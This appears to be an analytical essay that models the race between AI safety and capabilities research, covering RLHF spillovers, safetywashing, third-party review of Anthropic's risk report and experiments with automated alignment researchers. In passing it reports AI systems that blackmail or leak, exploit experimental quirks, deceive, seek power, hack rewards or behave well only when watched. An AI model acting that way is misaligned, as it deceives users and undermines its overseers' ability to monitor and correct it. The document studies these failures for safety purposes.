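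| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

More safety research helps less than it would if capabilities research stayed at the same pace, because the companies respond by speeding it up. If all three had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise capabilities research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. If one company alone cut its capabilities research to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%.

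These figures depend on Gan's inputs and assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities research. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The model leaves out income from customers and assumes that safety knowledge accumulates over time. Without that assumption, racing companies would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

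### How each field helps the other

The standard example of a safety method that helped capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a project of OpenAI's alignment team, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it on GPT-3, which could produce fluent text but often failed to do what users asked. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's outputs. They then trained a second model to predict those rankings, and trained GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model rated highly.

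The contractors preferred outputs from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, such as summarizing, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The method made the model safer, and it also made a better product with very little additional computing.

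In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the method was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A critic replied that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was like adding $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was responsible for most of that effect.

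The critic put total AI investment for the year at $200 to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that ChatGPT's release, counting all its effects, brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building very advanced systems. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks.

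Soon afterward, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable", and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, Bing is some evidence that RLHF mattered more to sales than Christiano had thought. Even then, it would not follow that RLHF changed timelines by much more than a few weeks.

Christiano also made the general argument that safety researchers probably cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up. This is a good reason to expect most spillovers to be small, but a few methods, such as RLHF, may account for most of the total effect.

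Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the claim that advancing capabilities does little harm if someone else would soon have done the same work. Christiano himself said that developing RLHF sooner had value even if others would eventually have developed it. If so, it must also be worse to cause harm sooner.

Capabilities research helps safety too. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before developers adapt it to a particular task. Pretraining makes models more robust and easier to monitor, as well as more accurate. An agent that understands the world better can accomplish more, but it may also avoid more unintended side effects. Stronger models are better subjects for study, and they can also be research tools. For example, the interpretability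 method that translates a network's internal activity into text works only because language models can write and read such text.

However, larger models are not better in every respect. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison of two Qwen models that can process images, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The larger model was much less likely to answer from the wording of a question alone (4.7% versus 27.5%), but more likely to go along with the user about an image (95.3% versus 72.4%).

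### Does helping safety more make the work good?

People whose work advances both fields sometimes defend it by saying that it helps safety more than capabilities. To test this claim, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring a method's effects on a safety goal and on general capabilities, and showing that it improves the balance between them, which they call the safety-capabilities ratio. For more cautious researchers, they suggest not advancing capabilities at all.

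Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a method that improves both by the usual amounts makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would have. To pass the test, a method can improve anomaly detection while leaving accuracy the same. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes a similar case, a training method that brought language models' text closer to human preferences while roughly preserving their abilities.

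Some researchers object that they need to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that safety researchers can rely on everyone else to advance capabilities.

A rising safety score can be misleading if the test mostly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score and correlated it with the model's safety scores. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 68% with the capability score. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

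| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −67% |
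| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

A company could train a larger model, report its higher scores on the first three tests and present ordinary progress as safety research. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that making models larger will not solve.

The behavior of AI agents seems to be one of those problems. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge did better at ordinary agent tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding these behaviors). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they included 40 models, so it is not good evidence that capability makes this behavior worse, but it gives no sign that capability prevents it either. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was largely unrelated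 to models' tendency to use dangerous capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models tested and also one of the most vulnerable, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, did much better.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvements in capability would predict. Researchers can therefore make progress on safety that capabilities work would not have produced.

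Even an accurately measured ratio does not account for time. As Soares argued, extra safety research does not make up for lost years if the slowest part of a safe plan has to be done one step after another.

For example, suppose a safe plan needs seven years of sequential work and three years of work that better methods could speed up, while a dangerous system is 11 years away. The safety field would finish in ten years, a year before the system arrives. Then someone invents a training method that makes the three-year part of the safety work 50% faster and all capabilities work 25% faster. The ratio of safety to capabilities progress improves, because the method's percentage boost to safety work is twice as large. But the safety field now finishes in nine years and the dangerous system arrives in 8.8, about ten weeks before the plan is ready.

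With these invented numbers, making capabilities work 1% faster shortens it by about 0.11 years, while making the three-year part of safety work 1% faster shortens it by only about 0.03 years. For small changes, a method would have to give that part of safety work nearly four times the percentage speedup it gives capabilities work to preserve the one-year margin. If it also sped up the seven sequential years, 1.1 times the speedup would be enough.

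A better rule is that work helps if it brings the safe plan forward by more than it does the dangerous system. RLHF may have brought the dangerous system forward by one to ten weeks, so it was worthwhile if it brought the safe plan forward by more than that. This is plausible, because many later safety methods also train models on human judgments, but nobody has measured it. A commenter on Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* warned that without such estimates, people can reach any conclusion they like and will be tempted to decide that their own work does more good than harm.

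### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work happens because customers want it, and counts of safety researchers miss most of the people who do it. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, avoid making up figures and stay within its permissions. The engineers who improve these things may never describe themselves as safety researchers. Some of their work would still help against a misaligned system, because the permissions, activity logs and off switches that limit ordinary mistakes can also limit deliberate misbehavior.

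Safety work done by commercial engineers could make a large difference. In the harder version of the hypothetical race, the safety field needed 15 years and the capabilities field needed 10. If commercial engineers did a third of the safety work, the safety field would finish the rest in 10 years, just as the dangerous system arrived.

But customers can reward only what they notice. People often like agreement, and Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic. A model that behaved well whenever anyone might be checking would also satisfy its customers, even if it had goals its developers never intended. And a customer who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a model that complies. Commercial demand is therefore likely to reduce frequent, visible failures much more than the rare or hidden ones that could cause a catastrophe.

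## The chance that a safe plan arrives first

In the hypothetical race between 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, each field finished on a fixed date. Real research is less predictable, so we can at most calculate the chance that the safe plan comes first. We can do this with simple models based on headcount, returns to headcount, difficulty and serial time. Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so the models are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show which inputs matter most.

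### One breakthrough on each side

Suppose each field needs a single breakthrough and is equally likely to make it in any month, however long it has been trying. A field's rate of success rises with its headcount raised to the power λ, and falls in proportion to the difficulty of its task. The chance that safety comes first is safety's share of the two rates added together:

P = 1 / (1 + (N_C/N_S)^λ · D_S/D_C)

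N_C and N_S are the numbers of capabilities and safety researchers. D_C and D_S are the difficulties of the two tasks, measured by the amount of work required rather than by completion date.

If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers 100 to one, the tasks are equally hard and λ is 0.5, the capabilities field works ten times as fast. The safety field then has a 9% chance of finishing first. Doubling the safety field reduces the ratio to 50, so the capabilities field works about seven times as fast and the chance rises to 12%. At the more realistic ratio of 20, the chance is 18%, and doubling the safety field raises it to 24%.

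The same formula shows how much certainty came from assuming fixed dates. In the hypothetical race, λ was 1 and safety needed five years while capabilities needed ten, so safety always won. If those figures are only averages, safety wins 67% of the time. In the harder version, where safety needs 15 years and capabilities still need ten, safety wins 40% of the time instead of never.

Relative difficulty affects the chance more than headcount does, because the exponent λ reduces the effect of headcount but not of difficulty. At λ = 0.5, making the safe plan half as hard raises the chance as much as quadrupling the safety field. If the two tasks are equally hard, the chance is 24% with 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher and 15% with 30. At a ratio of 20, the chance is 69% if the safe plan is a tenth as hard as the dangerous system, and 2% if it is ten times as hard.

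There is little evidence about whether a safe plan is harder to develop than dangerous AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that safe technology takes longer to build than harmful technology, and uses nuclear fusion as an example. Physicists built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but when the paper was written, nobody had generated electricity from controlled fusion. Fission is a counterexample, because Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled reactor in December 1942, more than two years before the first atomic bomb exploded.

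People who follow AI closely also disagree about how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could probably do what was needed if that mainly meant running its operations well and caring about safety, but that the outlook was grim for everyone if the problems went well beyond that.

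### Ten steps instead of one

Research programs usually need several results that build on one another. Suppose safety works at half the speed of capabilities. Safety would finish first a third of the time if each field needed one result, but only about 6.5% of the time if each needed ten.

Whenever either field completes a step, there is a 1/3 chance that the step is safety's. By the time the two fields have completed 19 steps between them, exactly one of them must have completed at least ten, and that field has won. Safety's chance is therefore the chance that at least ten of the 19 steps are its own, which the binomial formula gives:

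P = sum, for k from 10 to 19, of C(19, k) · (1/3)^k · (2/3)^(19 − k)

C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 19 steps belong to safety. The chance that exactly 10 steps belong to safety is 4.1%, that exactly 11 do is 1.7%, and that 12 or more do is 0.7%. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat used the same reasoning in the 17th century to divide the stakes of an unfinished game of chance.

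Having many steps hurts the slower field because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose a capabilities step takes one year on average and a safety step takes two. If each field needs one step, safety finishes a year later on average, but the standard deviation of that gap is 2.2 years, so safety often wins by luck. If each needs ten steps, the average gap is ten years and the standard deviation is only 7.1 years, so safety needs much better luck to win.

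For the same reason, catching up helps the safety field more in a long race. If the field doubles its staff at λ = 0.5, its chance of finishing first rises from 6.5% to 22% in the ten-step race, but only from 33% to 41% in the one-step race.

A less ambitious safe plan might also need fewer steps. If safety research moves at half the speed of capabilities research, and capabilities needs ten steps, safety has a 52% chance of finishing first if it needs five steps and an 82% chance if it needs three. If finding an adequate way to supervise AI systems takes far fewer discoveries than a full theory of their goals, aiming for supervision could help more than any plausible amount of hiring.

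### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Both models treat the problem's difficulty as known. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. By contrast, giving every child a laptop is hard, but somebody could estimate the cost.

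Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a threshold: people solve it once they have spent a certain amount of resources on it, and not before. If they are very unsure where the threshold is, a reasonable approximation is to spread their belief evenly over a logarithmic scale. For a safe plan that might need anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, this makes a requirement between 100 and 1,000 as likely as one between 100,000 and 1,000,000. The chance of success by the time researchers have done *z* researcher-years of work is:

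P = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Here *x* is the lowest plausible requirement and *y* the highest. A range from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years spans 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of the total work adds 7.5 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years therefore helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, although the second takes 100 times as much additional work.

The safety field has already covered part of that range. If it grew steadily from 50 technical researchers in 2015 to 600 in 2025 and continued at that pace, its total work by the end of 2026 comes to about 3,000 researcher-years. The problem evidently needs more than that. The remaining range, from 3,000 to 1,000,000, is 8.4 doublings, so the next doubling has a 12% chance of success. Failure so far makes the problem look harder overall, but it also raises the chance for the next doubling, because it rules out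 the easy cases that held part of the original probability.

A single researcher-year still adds very little to the chance of completing the plan. After the first 3,000 researcher-years, the next 1,000 have about a 5% chance of completing it. If the field reaches 100,000 without success, the next 1,000 will have a 0.4% chance.

With returns of this kind, steady exponential growth produces linear progress. If the field's total work doubles every three years, its chance of having a plan rises by about four percentage points a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also guessed that progress would be roughly linear, but slower. It put the risk from a superintelligent AI built in 2022 at 50% and estimated that alignment work would lower that risk by about one percentage point a year, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. It described these estimates as very uncertain.

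As an alternative, Cotton-Barratt discusses the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. With an arbitrarily chosen shape parameter of 0.2, each doubling of the work has a 13% chance of success, no matter how much work has already failed. Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution. If there was originally a 20% chance that no safe plan is possible, that chance rises to 28% after the first 3,000 researcher-years fail, and the next doubling has a 9% chance of success instead of 12%.

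The logarithmic rule also fails when part of the work is predictable. Suppose a safe plan needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing as well as the solution to the unknown problem. The first 1,000 researcher-years then cannot produce a plan, but going from 1,100 to 2,200 adds 27 percentage points to the chance of success, because the work left for the unknown problem rises from 100 to 1,200 researcher-years. If people instead know a slow but certain method, the chance of success jumps to 100% when they have done enough work to complete it.

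Researchers also can't easily tell, while they are working on a problem, whether an attempt failed because the approach was bad or because the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone facing this uncertainty and finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. This is a reason for somebody to revisit the attempt to understand neural networks fully, even though leading interpretability teams have moved away from it.

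A safe plan may consist of solutions to many problems rather than one. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to whole research fields, where benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount invested.

Headcount matters less if the difficulty of building the dangerous system is as uncertain as that of finding a safe plan. Suppose each task independently needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, spread evenly on a log scale, and each field finishes once it has done enough work. Safety's chance of finishing first is then (4 − *c*)²/32, where *c* is λ times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. At λ = 0.5, this chance is 50% for fields of equal size, 35% at a ratio of 20 and 28% at a ratio of 100, compared with 9% in the first model. Safety works ten times more slowly at a ratio of 100, but either task could be thousands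 of times harder than the other, which can outweigh the difference in speed.

### When labor is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work to reduce the risk of human extinction. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or solve a problem that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

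Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. Changing a field's direction helps more before the field has gone far the wrong way, and training is useful for more years if it comes first. Recruitment can compound because recruits may recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of later work. His last reason for starting early was serial time, which he called serial depth. He was least certain of this one, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, far fewer than the 25 in Soares's model of alignment.

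Ord cited a survey of experts that gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, which was then about 25 years away. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and leaving more of the direct research until later. That decade has passed, so by his reasoning direct research should now get a larger share of the effort.

Cotton-Barratt gave Ord a further reason to do some direct research early, as a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected. In that case the field will have done less work by then, so each extra researcher-year will have made more difference. In the unknown-difficulty model, adding 100 researcher-years now raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points if the dangerous system arrives when the field's total is 4,000 researcher-years, but by only 0.04 points if it arrives when the total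 is 40,000.

Suppose the same person recruits instead, and the recruits start work only after the early date. If the two dates are equally likely, each year spent recruiting has to produce 11 researcher-years to do as much good as a year of direct research. That is possible on Ord's estimate of a hundred, but it would be extraordinary in a field short of supervisors.

Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. In his view, this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work. Some can prepare for an early date while others do work that is useful only if there is more time.

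The value of this work also depends on what would have happened without it, as Cotton-Barratt stresses. A researcher might find a safe plan one year before somebody else would have. If the capabilities field has a constant rate of success and takes ten years on average, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding within any given year, so the earlier discovery would have about a 10% chance of determining whether the safe plan arrives first.

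### Serial time and the deadline

A serial minimum limits how much hiring can help in all these models, but its effect differs in each. Suppose a safe plan needs four years of sequential work on top of everything else, while the capabilities field has no such minimum and takes ten years on average.

In the one-breakthrough model, capabilities research must first go four years without succeeding, which has a 67% chance (e^(−4/10)). After that, the ordinary race begins. At a ratio of 20, safety's chance of succeeding first falls from 18% to 12%, and even with unlimited staff that chance could not exceed 67%.

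In the ten-step model, capabilities researchers can complete several steps during those four years, so safety's chance falls from 6.5% to 1.4%. But they are very unlikely to complete all ten steps that quickly, so a safety field with unlimited staff would have a 99% chance. If the serial minimum were 15 years, that field would have only a 7% chance. When the deadline is fairly predictable, hiring can help a great deal if the serial work fits before it, but hardly at all otherwise.

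The table adds two cases in which the difficulty of the safe plan is unknown but the date of the dangerous system is fixed. In both, 1,000 people work on safety and the field has already done 3,000 researcher-years of work. λ is 0.5 throughout.

| Case | Chance that safety is first | With twice the safety staff | With four extra serial years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough each, ratio of 100, equal difficulty | 9% | 12% | 6% |
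| One breakthrough each, ratio of 20, equal difficulty | 18% | 24% | 12% |
| One breakthrough each, ratio of 20, safe plan a tenth as hard | 69% | 76% | 46% |
| Ten steps each, safety at half speed | 6.5% | 22% | 1.4% |
| Unknown difficulty, dangerous system in ten years | 25% | 30% | 19% |
| Unknown difficulty, dangerous system in three years | 12% | 15% | 0% |

If safety work needs at least four serial years, a safe plan cannot arrive first in the last case, whatever the ratio of researchers. Even without a serial minimum, extra time raises the chance more than the same proportion of extra staff whenever λ is below 1. Doubling the three years to six would raise the chance from 12% to 19%, while doubling the staff would raise it only to 15%.

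Some models leave out headcount. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance that an advanced AI is aligned depends on how long its developer researches safety before deploying it. The chance rises with diminishing returns and approaches certainty if the developer waits forever. Leaving out headcount is reasonable if nearly all the work is serial. The model also assumes that the problem is solvable and that a developer keeps making progress while it waits.

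### What the models assume

The first two models assume that each field works at a constant rate, but both are growing. At the growth rates estimated for dedicated safety organizations and for capabilities research, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would rise from 20 to 35 over five years, lowering the chance in the one-breakthrough model from 18% to 14%. The models also use the same λ for both fields and treat a safe plan as finished when researchers discover it, although developers then have to adopt it.

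They also treat the race as a single event. If safe plans stop being safe as capabilities rise, the safety field has to win again at each new level of capability. A field with an 80% chance of winning at each of three levels has a 51% chance of winning at all three, if the results are independent. The results may not be independent, since a method that works at one level may be the basis for a method at the next, and a mistaken assumption can also carry over.

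In other models, safety research lowers the danger gradually instead of removing it on one date. These models avoid a sharp line between having a plan and not having one, but they depend on a different unknown number, which is how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured this.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the two fields progress independently. Their progress can be correlated in several ways, with different effects.

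As in the debate about economic growth, a tool that makes all research twice as fast hurts safety only if safety work has a minimum serial time that the tool cannot shorten. In the example with four serial years, halving the capabilities field's average completion time from ten years to five lowers the maximum chance that a safe plan arrives first from 67% to 45%, even with unlimited safety staff.

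Safety researchers may also have to wait for new models to study. Suppose they can start each of their ten steps only once the capabilities field has completed the step before it, so that the fifth safety step has to wait for the fourth generation of models. A safety field twice as fast as the capabilities field would win 93.5% of ten-step races if the two fields worked independently, but under this constraint it wins at most two-thirds of them. However fast it works, it can't start its last step until the ninth generation exists, and it has to finish that step before the tenth arrives.

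If developers had to solve alignment problems to build more capable systems, safety would benefit, because unsolved problems would delay the dangerous system as well as the safe one. But this would protect people only from failures that developers notice before they build the next model.

The difficulties of the two tasks may also be correlated, for example because both depend on how hard it is to understand intelligence. When the difficulties were independent, safety had a 35% chance of finishing first at a ratio of 20, because its task might happen to be much easier. If the tasks are always equally hard, the larger field always wins in that model. The ratio of researchers therefore matters more the more similar the two problems are.

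### How to tell who is ahead

So far, no catastrophe has happened and nobody has a safe plan for highly capable systems. In the one-breakthrough model, we can't infer from this which field will win, because each field's chance of success next month is the same however long it has been trying. In the ten-step model, the odds depend heavily on how many steps each field has completed. If both have completed four and safety works at half the speed of capabilities, safety has a 12% chance of finishing first. If safety has completed four and capabilities eight, that chance is 0.7%. Counting the completed steps, if it were possible, would improve a forecast more than a better count of researchers would.

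Nobody can directly measure progress toward a safe plan. The closest substitute is to ask why the most advanced AI systems have not caused a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence of progress only if good alignment or effective safeguards explain it. If the systems are not capable of causing one, the dangerous system has not arrived yet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 relies on all three explanations. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that the company would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. However, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

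METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, though only as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

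METR found that the capabilities field had probably not yet built a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and gave little sign that the safety field was close to a safe plan. If the risk is low only because capabilities are limited, it will not stay low as capabilities grow. It would be much better news for safety if reviewers judged a model capable of causing a catastrophe and still concluded that the risk was low because of its alignment or safeguards.

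Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Safety scores don't reliably show where the safety field stands either, because models can pass the tests for the wrong reasons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra thought it hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

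The speed of the capabilities field is easier to measure in principle, but companies have commercial reasons to hide it. In November 2026, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

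The other assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had the full evidence, were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

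## AI systems as safety researchers

A safety organization that wants more researchers has to find, train and supervise them, which takes years. If it uses automated researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and evaluate research with little human help, it can start more copies the same day. Its output then depends mainly on how much computing power it can buy and how well it can check the results, and much less on how many people it employs.

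Automated research is already cheap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which each agent cost about $22 an hour, including the computing power for its experiments. At that price, the $40 million that Open Philanthropy once offered for technical safety research would buy about 900 working years of 2,000 hours each, compared with the 600 that McAleese's 600 technical researchers work annually. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than a person's, but the safety field could still grow a great deal without hiring anyone.

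The capabilities field can buy the same AI agents, and it has more money. If a company spends 95% of its research computing on capabilities and 5% on safety, the ratio is 19 to one, no better than the present ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. But the company could change its computing ratio in a day by moving chips from one project to another.

More agents help only if somebody can tell which of their results are right. Suppose a company's safety agents produce 200 results a week and its staff can check 20. With twice as many agents, the staff would have 400 results to choose from but could still check only 20. If a program can do the checking, this limit largely disappears, although very large numbers of agents would still be hard to coordinate.

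### Anthropic's two experiments

The April experiment studied a small version of a problem people would face when supervising systems smarter than themselves. A weak model trains a stronger one by giving it example answers, some of them wrong. A score of 0% means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 100% means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers worked on this for seven days and reached 23%. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

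The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and, less well, on coding (47%). But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data in the experiment.

In August 2026, a broader experiment gave more encouraging results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models, one kind at a time. For each behavior, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five published tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents to see whether the improvement would carry over to it.

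| Failure | Behavior the agents tried to reduce | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up the truth to agree with the user | Pressure over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Doing harm or acting covertly to gain an advantage | Different text-based games |
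| Deception | Stating what the model privately knows is false | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Different occupations and a two-person scene |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | A different regulation (GDPR) |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in a game |
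| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five automated researchers then worked on the failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before any result was available. A monitoring model read the code and could reject it. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent then posted its score and code on a forum, where the other agents could build on them, and started another round. A run ended when the scores stopped rising, or after 48 hours at most.

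The rules excluded some shortcuts. An agent could not train the small model to imitate the agent or any other advanced model, or use test questions as training data. It also failed if it clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For each test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

fraction of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

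A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across all the tests for a given failure. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another would score 40% overall, while a method that failed to improve any one of the tests would score zero.

According to a summary by Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents conversations to provoke bad behavior in another. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Using several tests at once seems to have helped the methods generalize, because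 those that agents developed against a single test did not.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for the same tests. The participants had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea for each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers paid the participants $150 an hour, while running the model behind each agent cost about $4 an hour.

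This comparison favors the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But Anthropic reported that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so one of those six people must have closed more than 60% of the gap.

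Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. If this holds for other safety problems with good tests, automation would ease the field's shortage of experienced supervisors.

The researchers also tried having a weaker model align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. A developer that wanted each model to align the next would need results like this, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced its final score, so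 a high score may not mean equally good behavior elsewhere.

The small models also lost more ability than the pass mark suggests. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so these methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their methods might have harmed abilities they did not measure, and that they had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also thought researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas than their 28 participants.

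The experiment's largest limitation is that every failure already had a test. Another version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Whether capabilities research speeds up more

AI agents also speed up capabilities research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the poll, says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

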